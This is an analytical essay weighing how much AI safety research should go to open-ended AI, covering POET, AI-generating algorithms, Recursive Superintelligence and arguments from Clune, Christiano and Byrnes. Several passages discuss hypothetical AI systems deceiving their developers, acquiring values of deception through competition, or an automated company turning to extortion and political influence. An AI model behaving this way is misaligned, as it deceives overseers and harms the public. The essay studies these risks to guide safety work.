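# How Much AI Safety Research Should Go to Open-Ended AI?

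## What is open-ended AI, and what is the decision about safety research?

Open-ended AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies systems that keep inventing new problems, solutions and sometimes learning algorithms, with no final goal. The idea comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software. Its usual model is biological evolution, which has produced new organisms for billions of years without aiming at any of them. In most machine learning, by contrast, people pick a task, define a measure of success and train a system until it scores well.

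Some researchers think open-ended methods could be the first to produce general AI, which Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) roughly defines as AI at least as smart as humans. At least one company, Recursive, agrees. Its announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, calls self-improving AI built on open-ended algorithms the "fastest path to superintelligence". AI safety research looks for technical ways to prevent AI behavior that designers never intended. The field has a limited number of researchers, and whether some of them should work specifically on open-ended systems depends first on what those systems are.

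### Directed search and open-ended search

"Search" here means any procedure that tries candidates and builds on the better ones. Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) call a search *directed* when the researcher writes down a formal objective and the algorithm adjusts the weights to meet it. In an *open-ended* search, the researcher sets up conditions and hopes that something complex or intelligent will emerge among the many results.

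They contrast the two kinds of search by comparing what the experimenter wants with what the algorithm rewards. In directed search these are nearly the same, since someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is closer to a guess about which pressures will eventually produce what the experimenter wants. Someone who wants intelligence and copies evolution will reward survival and reproduction, not intelligence itself. Tierra, a digital ecosystem from 1991, shows how different the results can be from the initial set-up. Its designer seeded a shared computer memory with one self-copying program, and evolution produced parasites, then parasites of the parasites.

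Ecoffet and colleagues apply the distinction to both evolutionary methods and gradient descent, so it doesn't depend on the type of algorithm. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

### POET, step by step

The clearest worked example is Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), an algorithm that Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built at Uber AI Labs. POET invents obstacle courses while training agents to cross them.

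The agents are two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional simulator. Each has four motors, one for each hip and knee, and a small neural network that controls them using 24 sensor readings. A walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or wasting effort, and loses 100 for falling over. Wang and colleagues call a course solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

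A run begins with a single flat course and a single walker with random weights. From there POET repeats three operations.

In POET, a short list of numbers describes each course: the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. Once a walker scores 200 or more on its course, POET can make a new course by copying that one and changing some of the numbers at random. It then tests a walker on the new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard for now) or above 300 (too easy). Among the remaining new courses, it favours the most novel. When the population grows past its limit (20 courses in the larger experiments), POET removes the oldest course.

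It trains each walker on that walker's own course. The method is called evolution strategies, and despite the name it amounts to estimating a gradient by trial and error. At each step POET makes 512 copies of the walker, gives the weights of copy number $i$ a small random nudge $\epsilon_i$, and records the score $s_i$ that the copy gets on the course. It then shifts the walker's own weights $w$ by an amount proportional to the nudges added up, each multiplied by its score:

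$$\Delta w\propto\sum_i s_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Copies that score well pull the weights towards themselves.

At intervals, it also tests walkers on one another's courses. If a walker does better on a course than that course's current walker, a copy of the better one replaces the current one.

One episode shows why swapping walkers between courses matters. On the flat course, a walker had learnt to shuffle along in a crouch, which worked but was slow. At iteration 400 that course produced an offspring with small stumps, which a designer who cared only about flat ground would have had no reason to add. The walker there inherited the crouch and kept stumbling, but several hundred iterations later it had learnt to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175 the upright walker moved back to the flat course, replaced the crouching one and kept improving. Given 3,000 iterations, the crouching gait reached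 309 points and the upright one 349. Wang and colleagues also left the crouching walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations without swapping, and it never learnt to stand.

To compare POET with directed search, the researchers took courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new walkers on them with the same optimiser. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course of wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, against the threshold of 230. The walkers stopped at obstacles because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. The researchers also tried training walkers on a sequence of steadily harder courses leading directly to the target, with the same computing budget. This often worked for the easiest class of target but fell well short on the harder ones. POET with transfers disabled solved no course in the hardest class.

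The comparison favors POET because the test courses are ones it had already solved, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. They showed that an open-ended search solved courses that a search aimed directly at them did not.

POET contains plenty of directed search, since every walker trains towards a fixed score on its own course. The open-ended part is the process around the walkers, which has no target course and no end point. Even that process is limited. Clune points out that the simulator cannot produce doors, swimming or chess, and *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes the original as only a step towards a process that invents and solves ever more complex challenges without bound.

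### A definition, and a dispute about it

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter definition of open-endedness than "keeps inventing new things", which is too loose to test. A system produces a sequence of artifacts (courses, papers, game strategies), and an observer tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

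Novelty means that $\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. If the observer stops learning at any time $t$, whatever it sees later will always be followed by something harder for it to predict.

Learnability: $\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall T>t'>t:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. Seeing more of the history always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

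A television showing random static fails on novelty, because once the observer has worked out the statistics of the static, there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails on learnability, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. A productive research laboratory passes on both, at least for a student in the field, because later papers can always surprise the student and earlier ones help make sense of them. The result depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. An engineering student finds the designs new and can learn from them, a mouse can't learn from them, and an alien who already knows all of aerospace finds nothing new in them.

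On this definition open-endedness can also run out. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to plateau once its agents can handle every terrain the encoding allows. They estimate that AdA, an agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, stayed open-ended for about a month. Foundation models, the large networks behind chatbots, do not qualify when their training data is fixed, since an observer who can model the data will eventually stop being surprised. (They concede that regular retraining on new data complicates this.)

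Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as open-ended because its strategies kept surprising and teaching human experts. Yet AlphaGo trained towards a single fixed goal, winning at Go. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same definition, but then adds the condition that open-ended AI explores without an explicit goal. Most of the safety argument depends on this added condition. For deciding where safety researchers should work, it is therefore more useful to define *open-ended search* as a process that keeps producing new and increasingly complex artifacts without a fixed final objective. This definition includes POET but excludes AlphaGo.

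A more recent objection goes deeper. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, point out that an agent could produce novel and learnable behaviour for ever without getting better at anything. They propose to measure how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward. If $\theta$ is the unknown state of the environment and $A$ the agent's action, the "bit-equivalent" of an expected reward $\rho$ is

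$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A),$$

the least information about $\theta$ that an action must carry to earn $\rho$ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity, averaged over time, growing in proportion to time. A row of ten slot machines fails, because naming the best machine never takes more than $\log 10$ units of information. Infinitely many machines with independent payouts fail as well. One environment that passes has an endless row of switches, each with its own hidden value, and the average value is negative. Flipping switches blindly loses, and each further gain means finding out about more switches.

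The objection matters for planning safety work, because a system that keeps surprising us without ever becoming more capable is much less worrying. But the theory so far covers only simple one-step choice problems, like choosing which slot machine to play, and it can't yet be used to tell which real systems are open-ended.

### AI-generating algorithms

POET invents courses for a walker. Clune, who helped build it, proposes a much larger version called an *AI-generating algorithm*, or AI-GA, which would itself learn how to produce general AI. He contrasts it with what he calls the manual path, in which researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time (such as types of memory, attention mechanisms and ways to explore) and then have to combine dozens or hundreds of them into one working machine. Clune thinks, with high uncertainty, that the AI-GA path is more likely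 to produce general AI first.

An AI-GA would rest on three pillars, in each of which an algorithm designs something that people now design. The first is the architecture, meaning how a network's parts connect. The second is the learning algorithm, the rule by which the network improves with experience. The third, which includes POET, is the supply of training environments. Clune considers this pillar the least understood and probably the hardest.

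All three pillars involve learning at two levels. An *inner loop* is the learning a single candidate does, such as a walker practising on its course. An *outer loop* searches over candidates, their learning rules or their environments. On Earth, evolution is the outer loop, and the learning an animal does in its lifetime is the inner loop. The outer loop can be slow and wasteful as long as it eventually produces fast learners.

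That comparison can lead people to call AI-GAs an evolutionary approach, and Clune complains that they do so even after he tells them otherwise. The outer loop can use many methods, including gradients, evolution and possibly Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to choose the next candidate.

Clune says an AI-GA need not be open-ended. Someone could launch one with the target of passing the Turing test, and it would halt once it had produced a general AI that passed. An algorithm that generated musical innovations forever would be open-ended but would never produce general AI. Hughes and colleagues make the same distinction.

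Clune's own work on the third pillar includes a method that is neither evolutionary nor open-ended. In a Generative Teaching Network, one network, the teacher, generates training data, and a second network, the student, learns from it. In the outer loop, the researchers test the student on a fixed task, recognising handwritten digits, and then use gradients to trace its errors back through its whole training and adjust the teacher. For something as ambitious as general AI, though, Clune expects fixed targets to mislead the search, and he prefers open-ended generation of environments.

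### Three routes to general AI

"Manual path" is a poor label for the main alternative today. The most capable current systems come from *scaled gradient training*, in which large neural networks learn by gradient descent with increasing amounts of data, computing power and reinforcement-learning tasks (tasks in which the system learns from rewards). People do most of the work of designing the training pipelines, but they don't build the systems by combining hundreds of separate parts, as the manual path would. Clune allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that if the manual path came down to learning everything from a few basic principles, it would start to look more like an AI-GA. He also expected hybrids that would be hard to classify as either.

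For deciding where safety work should go, it is more useful to ask how much of the progress toward general AI comes from open-ended search. On the *gradient-only route*, scaled gradient training produces general AI, and open-ended search plays no important part. On the *hybrid route*, a large part of the progress comes from open-ended search built around gradient-trained models. Hughes and colleagues favour something like this, with language models proposing variations on earlier artifacts and judging which ones people would find interesting. On the *from-scratch route*, an open-ended process produces general AI with little reliance on models pretrained on human data.

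The boundaries between the three routes are blurry. A laboratory that uses a little evolutionary search to tidy up its code is still on the gradient-only route. "From scratch" is also relative, since Clune says an AI-GA would start with some building blocks, such as neural networks. He also suggests that the environment generator might have access to the internet, which would move the AI-GA closer to the hybrid. Both the from-scratch and hybrid routes could still use gradients in both loops.

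### The decision

The decision is how many of the next hundred researcher-years of AI safety work should go to dedicated work on open-ended systems. A researcher-year is one person working for one year. Dedicated work addresses problems that arise because a system is open-ended. Ecoffet and colleagues see the central problem as whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe without losing the creativity that made it worth running. A study of how to read the internals of neural networks in general would not count as dedicated work, even if it later proved useful on an open-ended system.

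Zero and thirty are both possible answers. Ecoffet and colleagues argue for a separate safety agenda and Sheth and colleagues call for dedicated research, but showing that work is worth doing is not enough to decide how much of it to do, because each year spent on it is unavailable for other work. The number depends on five things, and none of them is enough to determine it alone. For instance, even a very likely route would give little reason for dedicated work if ordinary safety research already covered it.

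1. How likely is it that general AI arrives by the hybrid route or the from-scratch route? The two need separate estimates, because evidence for one may say little about the other.
2. How dangerous would such a system be, compared with one from the gradient-only route?
3. How much of the safety work done for scaled gradient training would carry over? The more it does, the less is left for dedicated researchers to add.
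4. Is dedicated work productive? It may be hard to make progress on systems that nobody has built yet. Returns also diminish, so the first few researchers on a neglected problem may achieve far more than the fiftieth.
5. When must the work start? Some problems have a lead time, years of consecutive work that extra staff cannot compress. A small early investment can also have option value, if it makes a larger one possible later should the evidence call for it.

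## Why do some researchers want early safety work on open-ended AI?

Some researchers want to start early because they think that open-ended methods might produce general AI first, that an AI produced this way would be more dangerous than one from the gradient-only route, and that very few people are working on the problem. Clune made all three points in the 2019 paper that proposed AI-GAs, along with some of the better arguments against them.

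### Could open-ended methods get there first?

Clune starts from the history of machine learning, and computer vision is his clearest example. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand, with poor results. Then they hand-designed detectors for features such as edges and textures, and trained a learning algorithm to use them. From around 2012 they had enough data and computing power to train the whole system from data, which worked better and adapted more easily to new tasks. By 2019 the best-performing network on ImageNet, a heavily studied image-classification benchmark, had an architecture found by a search algorithm. Clune expects learning to replace the other hand-designed parts too, including the learning algorithms and the training environments.

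He also cites the "bitter lesson" of Richard Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, that simple methods able to use massive computing power eventually beat methods that build in a lot of human knowledge. An AI-GA would be extremely expensive to run, but it could use almost any amount of computing power.

Clune aimed both arguments at the manual path, and they are much weaker against scaled gradient training. This approach is also fairly simple, relies mostly on learning and can make use of more computing power, so the bitter lesson supports it at least as well. In the historical vision examples, the learned system optimised a target that people had fixed, such as classification accuracy. These examples therefore support learning over hand-design, but not open-ended search over directed search.

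Clune supports that step with a separate argument that fixed targets fail when the goal is very ambitious. Sometimes the target gives no signal. In an example he borrows from the open-endedness researchers Stanley and Lehman, selecting bacteria for IQ scores would never produce human intelligence, because all the bacteria would score the same. At other times the target rewards steps that lead to a dead end. Engineers rewarded only for heating food faster would not have invented the microwave oven, which came out of radar research.

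The bacteria example doesn't fit today's large models well. They already get meaningful scores on tests of reasoning, so a search that starts from them has a signal to follow. Dead ends are still a worry, as POET's crouching walker showed on a small scale. We need experiments, rather than stories about microwaves, to find out how often dead ends trap a training run that starts from a capable model.

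Clune's objection that the manual path to AI requires someone to combine all the parts is now weak, because scaled gradient training has largely avoided the problem. The most ambitious attempts he could cite in 2019 combined roughly six to thirteen components. He compared the full task to the Apollo programme and doubted that a research culture of small teams and frequent papers was suited to it.

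Evolution is a better argument for AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs). It produced the human mind from simple replicators, and for Clune this makes them the only approach that is certain to be able to work. But evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", so it doesn't show that the approach can work with much less. Clune is betting that researchers can isolate the ingredients that mattered and reduce the computation by several orders of magnitude. He concedes that the shortage of computing power favours the manual path, which uses it more efficiently, and he expected manual methods to produce the better systems in the near to middle term. He would be much more confident that AI-GAs would beat the manual path if vastly more computing power became available overnight.

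Rohin Shah, the safety researcher behind the Alignment Newsletter, thought AI-GAs were a natural thing to pursue but harder than they looked. They need so much data that people would have to simulate most of the environments. Shah suspected that the complexity of the real world was crucial to the evolution of intelligence, and that simulating anything comparable would be very difficult. Neural MMO, a simulated game world for large numbers of agents, seemed to him nowhere near complex enough.

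A reader replied in the comments that complex virtual worlds are cheap to build. Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a huge generated landscape, cost at most what it takes to pay about 25 developers for ten years, and one person wrote its core in his spare time over two years. The reader thought that a small, competent team with $10 million to $100 million could build a sufficiently complex world, and perhaps custom chips to run it fast enough.

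That may be right about how much work the programming takes, but it leaves open whether such a world would push agents towards general intelligence, and neither side offers a measure of complexity that would settle the question. Some of Clune's own remarks support Shah. He argues that no amount of self-play at Go or virtual football will produce an agent that writes poetry or does science, because the players' environment is fixed. He proposes a generator that could produce any possible learning environment, a property he calls "Darwin Complete", but admits that there may be too many such environments to search.

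Shah's objection applies mainly to the from-scratch route. On the hybrid route, the search starts with models that have already learned a lot about the real world from human data, and it can work on real software and real research problems instead of a simulated landscape.

Hughes and colleagues go further than Clune and claim that superhuman AI is impossible without open-endedness. They argue that a superhuman system would have to keep producing things that people had not thought of but could still learn from, which is roughly how they define open-endedness.

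This supports the first premise less than it seems to. Hughes and colleagues' definition counts AlphaGo as open-ended, so it would also count a gradient-only system that kept making discoveries. Even if they are right, then, general AI need not come from open-ended search in the narrower sense used here.

### Would it be more dangerous?

Clune gives several reasons for thinking so, and they need separate treatment because some are much stronger than others.

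The AI might arrive suddenly. An AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process. Clune imagines a scientist putting the right ingredients together, so that an amount of computing power that had never produced much of interest sets off an open-ended process. The scientist might start the experiment, go to sleep and find out in the morning. Clune thinks this is unlikely to happen soon and expects signs of progress beforehand, but he also thinks a large jump is possible when nobody believes an AI-GA is close.

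A good reply appears in the comments on the Alignment Newsletter. One commenter couldn't see how an AI-GA would fit into any existing account of how AI might turn out safely. Another was also pessimistic about the version in Clune's paper, because it involves an abrupt jump, but thought gradual progress more likely. In that case, the computation would keep producing better learning algorithms, and people would get better at adapting them to real tasks. Eventually one of these systems would try to deceive its developers and fail. The developers would notice, and then fix the problem, abandon the approach or keep to less capable systems. The commenter still expected such systems to have "weird alien drives" by default, so the optimism depends on a failed deception warning developers in time.

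This works only if an early attempt at deception fails visibly and the developers are then willing to change course. Clune gives a reason to doubt that they would be. He struggles to think of any powerful technology that humanity didn't invent soon after it could.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in a report for Anthropic that the company's benchmark scores improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance with code. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR warned of "substantial uncertainty" and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. If the estimate is right, AI is already speeding up AI development considerably, but a doubling of pace looks more like the commenter's gradual course than Clune's overnight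 surprise. The estimate is weak evidence about the from-scratch route, because Anthropic builds its models by scaled gradient training, and a from-scratch run might show very little until it works.

The values of such a system are a problem however fast it arrives. People have less control over an AI that an algorithm generates than over one they build piece by piece. Clune worries that researchers might copy the harshest part of evolution by making agents compete to survive. This could favour violence, deception and cunning, even if nobody intended it. Some organisations will be tempted to use ruthless competition if it is the faster way to general AI, or if people believe it is.

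How serious this is depends on how researchers set up the search. Open-ended search doesn't require a struggle for survival, and although POET's walkers replace one another on courses, they gain nothing by deceit. Shah points out in the Alignment Newsletter that AI-GAs closely resemble mesa-optimisation, a problem safety researchers were already studying, in which training produces a model that itself optimises for some goal, possibly not the one its designers wanted. In an AI-GA, however, the powerful inner optimiser is the intended product, which makes it more likely to appear. The resemblance also means that the gradient-only route shares part of the danger, and that research aimed at that route may help with AI-GAs.

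Clune also has a moral worry about the search. Evolution caused an enormous amount of animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and a digital version might do the same to agents that can feel. This would be a reason for restraint even if the final system were safe, and research on the final system's safety wouldn't prevent this suffering.

Opacity is the weakest of these reasons. People who build a machine piece by piece should have some idea of what each piece does, whereas an AI-GA would probably produce a very large black box. But Clune concedes that ordinary neural networks were already black boxes in 2019, and that larger ones might be so hard to understand that an AI-GA's extra opacity would make no difference. The gap is even smaller when the alternative is a model made by scaling up gradient training, which nobody builds piece by piece either.

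One of Clune's experiments suggests an extra difficulty. In the Generative Teaching Network, a teacher network makes training data for a student network. The teacher's images looked nothing like handwritten digits, yet the student learnt to recognise real digits from them four times faster than it did from real examples. People can inspect ordinary training data to see what a model learnt from, but they would have learnt almost nothing from inspecting these images. The experiment had a fixed target, though, so the difficulty comes from letting an algorithm create the training data, whether or not the search is open-ended.

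Opacity also affects when the work should start. Clune expects people to eventually learn a lot about how such systems work, but thinks it might take many years. Safety depends most on how much people understand around the time that very powerful AI first appears.

### How neglected is it?

According to Clune, tens of thousands of researchers were pursuing the manual path in 2019 and very few were pursuing AI-GAs. The Alignment Newsletter also described the AI-GA approach as much more neglected. Both were talking about research on building AI-GAs. A shortage of that research doesn't show that safety work on AI-GAs was too scarce, since a few safety researchers may be enough when almost nobody is building them.

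That defence of the status quo is weaker now that investors are funding related work. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on start-ups that want AI to improve AI, gives an incomplete count of more than $3 billion invested in six months and more than $5 billion since the start of the year. The total includes $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, the company of David Silver, one of AlphaGo's main developers. Self-improvement and open-endedness differ, so only part of this money is going into open-ended methods. Still, far more people have the means to build such systems than in 2019. Unless safety work has grown at a similar rate, it is more neglected relative to the risk than it was then.

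Researchers may also neglect a problem for a good reason, such as not knowing how to make progress on it. Shah regretted that Clune's paper called for deep engagement with safety researchers but proposed no ideas for reducing the risks. A year later, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman partly addressed this with a list of open questions, though the list doesn't show that anyone can answer them yet.

### What the conclusion needs

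Clune concludes that "it is essential to invest in AI-GA-specific AI safety research". He wants people who work on AI-GAs to communicate constantly with safety researchers, and ideally to do safety research themselves.

This conclusion doesn't require open-ended AI to be likely. Let $p$ be the probability that general AI arrives by an open-ended route, whether hybrid or from-scratch. Suppose that one more researcher-year of dedicated work would lower the chance of disaster on that route by $a$. A researcher-year of ordinary safety work would lower it by $c$ on that route, through carry-over, and by $b$ on the gradient-only route. If dedicated work does nothing for the gradient-only route, the next researcher does more good on dedicated work when

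$$p\,(a-c)>(1-p)\,b.$$

Dedicated work can be the better choice even if $p$ is below one half. If $p$ is 10%, it is better when its advantage over ordinary work on the open-ended route, $a-c$, is more than nine times $b$. That is a large advantage, but with diminishing returns it isn't absurd if many people already do ordinary safety work and hardly anyone does the dedicated kind.

The inequality also suggests that the second premise should focus more on whether the dangers of open-ended AI are different than on whether they are greater. If an open-ended system were far more dangerous than a gradient-trained one, but in ways that ordinary safety research already covers, $a$ and $c$ would be nearly equal, and the sensible response would be more ordinary research. A system that was no more dangerous overall could still justify dedicated work if it was dangerous in different ways. A sudden jump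 and values bred by competition are more likely to be distinct dangers of this kind than opacity is.

Clune makes a similar point about low probabilities with an asteroid. If there were a 1% chance of one ending civilisation in the coming decades, we would be foolish not to start discussing how to track it and stop it. The comparison is a fair argument for doing some work, but it can't tell us how much. (His remark that even a 1% to 5% chance of getting there first should attract corresponding resources is about building AI-GAs, not about making them safe.)

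Justifying an early start takes more argument than justifying the work itself. If progress is gradual and the warnings are clear, researchers could wait until they know which systems to study. Waiting is risky if progress is sudden or if understanding the systems takes many years, and Clune thinks both are possible.

### Where the proponents stand in 2026

Clune is now helping to build the kind of system he warned about. He is one of the eight co-founders of Recursive Superintelligence, the company that calls open-ended self-improvement the fastest path to superintelligence. According to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), the company had fewer than 30 staff and was valued at $4.65 billion when it announced its plans in May. GV, Google's venture capital arm, led the funding with Greycroft, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD also invested.

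Most of the money is going to computing power, which Clune saw in 2019 as the main thing AI-GAs lacked. In July, Recursive signed a $410 million multi-year deal with Amazon's cloud business. *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that this is about two-thirds of the funds raised and that the company calls it the smallest such deal it will sign.

GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, an investor's account and so hardly neutral, describes a plan for a system that would identify its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. If that worked, people would no longer be setting the measure of success, and Clune's worry about losing control of a system's values would fully apply.

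The company's published results are much more modest. The Decoder pointed out that it had no concrete technical results at launch. In June, a month later, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) claimed the best results to date on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips. The system proposes an idea, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment, but it does this "for a target objective". That is directed search by the definitions used here, even if the company means it as a step towards something open-ended. In October Huxiu still wrote that Recursive had shown no verifiable results, so for now the benchmark figures seem to rest on the company's own account.

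In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he worries about AI safety and has lost sleep over his choice to do this work. He believes superintelligence could cure all diseases and create great abundance, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He also believes self-improving AI is inevitable, so the best he can do is help make it safe.

The claim that self-improving AI is inevitable is the weaker half of this argument. Even if someone will eventually build it, the date isn't fixed, and a well-funded company with a strong team could bring it forward. That would leave less time for the safety research that Clune himself has called essential. His best reply is that careful people should be among the first to build it, but the strength of that reply depends on how careful they are.

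Clune adds that open-ended methods can make AI safer. He and others at Recursive have used them to search automatically for surprising capabilities and failures in existing models, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. This work is useful, but it mostly applies open-ended search to the safety of existing models and doesn't show how to keep an open-ended system under control.

Recursive's safety commitments are general. The company says on its home page that it "will prioritize safety" and must make sure the system helps humanity flourish. In Amazon's press release about the computing deal, Recursive describes AI that runs experiments on how to "safely improve itself". Clune promises to put safety and alignment first and to "scale those efforts as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. None of these statements includes a safety budget, a number of safety staff or a condition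 under which the company would stop.

The promise to scale safety work as the technology improves is also hard to reconcile with what Clune wrote in 2019, that an AI-GA might make a large jump in capability that nobody expects. The policy is reasonable if capabilities rise gradually and the company can see them rising. If they might jump unexpectedly, the safety work has to be finished beforehand, while the system still looks harmless.

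## Why do others want safety research concentrated on scaled gradient training?

Finishing safety work while a system still looks harmless usually means working on something nobody can examine yet. Other researchers would rather assign scarce safety staff to existing systems, which today are large models built by scaled gradient training. Their four main arguments differ in how much work on open-ended AI they allow for.

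### Start with the AI that people know how to build

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that people would build general AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. They would take existing techniques, probably reinforcement learning, add an enormous amount of computing power and adjust the settings. He called the result *prosaic* AI and argued that it should probably be the largest focus of research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

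Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate, and nobody knew how to express human wishes that way. Christiano imagined using reinforcement learning to run an automated company that maximises profit. While the company is weak, the law constrains it and it probably benefits people. If it became much more powerful than its owners and the police, it could also make money by influencing governments or through extortion. Developers might agree to restrict such systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few defectors could soon overtake everyone else.

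This argument holds even if prosaic AI isn't the most likely outcome. Christiano said only that its chance was more than 10%, and thought that was enough to justify the work given how badly prepared people would be. He also expected the work to be useful if he was wrong, because whatever people built instead would probably share many of prosaic AI's techniques and some of its problems. And he thought prosaic AI was more likely if general AI comes soon, which is when present work matters most.

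He had a neat answer to the worry that important details were still unknown, such as the architecture of the networks. Suppose a detail could turn out in several ways, with probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_n$. In the worst case, work tailored to one possibility is worth $v$ if that possibility comes true and nothing otherwise. A researcher who knows the answer in advance gets $v$. A researcher who has to guess picks the likeliest possibility and gets $q_{\max}v$ on average. Knowing in advance therefore makes the work more valuable by a factor of at most

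$$\frac{v}{q_{\max}\,v}=\frac{1}{q_{\max}}.$$

If four architectures are equally likely, an hour of safety work done after researchers know which one will be built is worth at most four hours done before. Christiano thought the real difference was smaller, because the alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on the details of the architecture.

Christiano conceded that no proposal was ready to implement and that the details might become critical later. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation, thought it was probably infeasible to align prosaic AI without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano couldn't rule this out, but he thought the evidence was weak, and that proof of infeasibility would be valuable because it would give developers a reason to coordinate. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says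 he is optimistic partly because many algorithmic problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible, which inclines him to think that safety problems are reasonably likely to be easy.

The 10% argument has the same form as Clune's asteroid comparison, in which even a small chance of disaster justifies some preparation. Anyone who accepted the 10% argument for prosaic AI in 2016 should at least consider it for open-ended AI now. Prosaic AI differed, though, because researchers could describe it well enough to work on it.

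"Prosaic" AI can also include systems that use more than gradient training. A system that wraps an evolutionary search around a language model may contain no new idea about intelligence, so general AI could be a hybrid of this kind and still be prosaic. Christiano's argument is a much stronger reason to postpone work on the from-scratch route, where nobody knows what a successful system would look like, than to ignore hybrids.

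### An outer loop gets too little information

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, doubts that anything like the from-scratch route will succeed. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he rejects the idea that people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as evolution built the human brain. He defines this idea by three features. First, people write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one. Second, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people can't tell by looking at the result why it learns anything. Third, the inner algorithm is the AGI, and it can keep building new knowledge after the outer one has stopped. Byrnes can imagine AGI with two of these features, but not with all three.

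He first argues from precedent. Engineers learned to build flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics and trying things out, not by breeding machines over many generations. People also invented all the well-known learning algorithms themselves.

Byrnes thinks this is because automated search suits things that are very complicated but take little compute to run. An image classifier, for example, has to capture what trucks look like and can run thousands of times a second. Automated search suits learning algorithms less well, because they work by a few general principles and running one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

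The cost of each test leads to his main argument, which is about information. Suppose every candidate has to learn about the world from scratch before anyone can tell how good it is. Byrnes guesses that this would take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. If a search tests $N$ candidates in each round and keeps only the best, each choice supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information about the design. After $R$ rounds the total is at most

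$$R\,\log_2 N.$$

A search that tests 1,000 candidates a month for ten years would run 120 rounds and gain about 10 bits from each. The total of 1,200 bits equals 150 characters of plain text. These numbers are an illustration, and Byrnes himself speaks of "dozens of bits". He thinks so little information probably couldn't specify a learning algorithm that the programmers would never have thought of, so they would have to design the algorithm and leave the search to tune its settings. Ordinary training gets far more information. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, learned from many gigabytes of data, but people wrote its learning algorithm.

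In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope makes the related point that developers do better to use their computing power for one big model than for millions of small training runs. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden leap in AI capabilities.

One reader called Byrnes's post a straw man and said it ignored the bitter lesson, Clune's case for AI-GAs and a line of research on evolving better optimisers. One of the reader's examples was a search for new reinforcement-learning algorithms by Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021), which arrived at temporal-difference learning. In this standard method, a system corrects its forecast of future reward by comparing it with its next forecast.

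Byrnes replied that the search had designed only a loss function, the formula for the error that training tries to reduce. To run the best algorithm it found, he would have to write probably many thousands of lines of code, all based on what people already knew about reinforcement learning, before adding the formula. The search had chosen that formula from fewer than $2^{104}$ possibilities, so by his count it supplied at most 104 bits, or 13 characters of text. Temporal-difference learning was among the possibilities because the researchers had made sure their search could express existing methods. They could also read the winning formula and explain why it made sense, so it was not a black box.

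This answers that example well, but it concerns one search over a space that people had deliberately made small. It doesn't show how far a search could get with more computing power or quicker tests. Byrnes allowed that general AI might be only a few more outer-loop searches away, though he doubted it. Another commenter agreed that research on learned learning algorithms had made weak progress, and took this as a reason to expect a fully automated approach to need something like $10^{33}$ operations instead of $10^{28}$. That 100,000-fold increase would mean a long delay but would not make the approach impossible.

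Other objections concerned GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 can often do a new task when its prompt includes a few examples, even though its weights don't change. Shah asked whether this counted as a learning algorithm. If it does, gradient descent, an automated search, has already found a learning algorithm that nobody designed. A second commenter raised the same problem.

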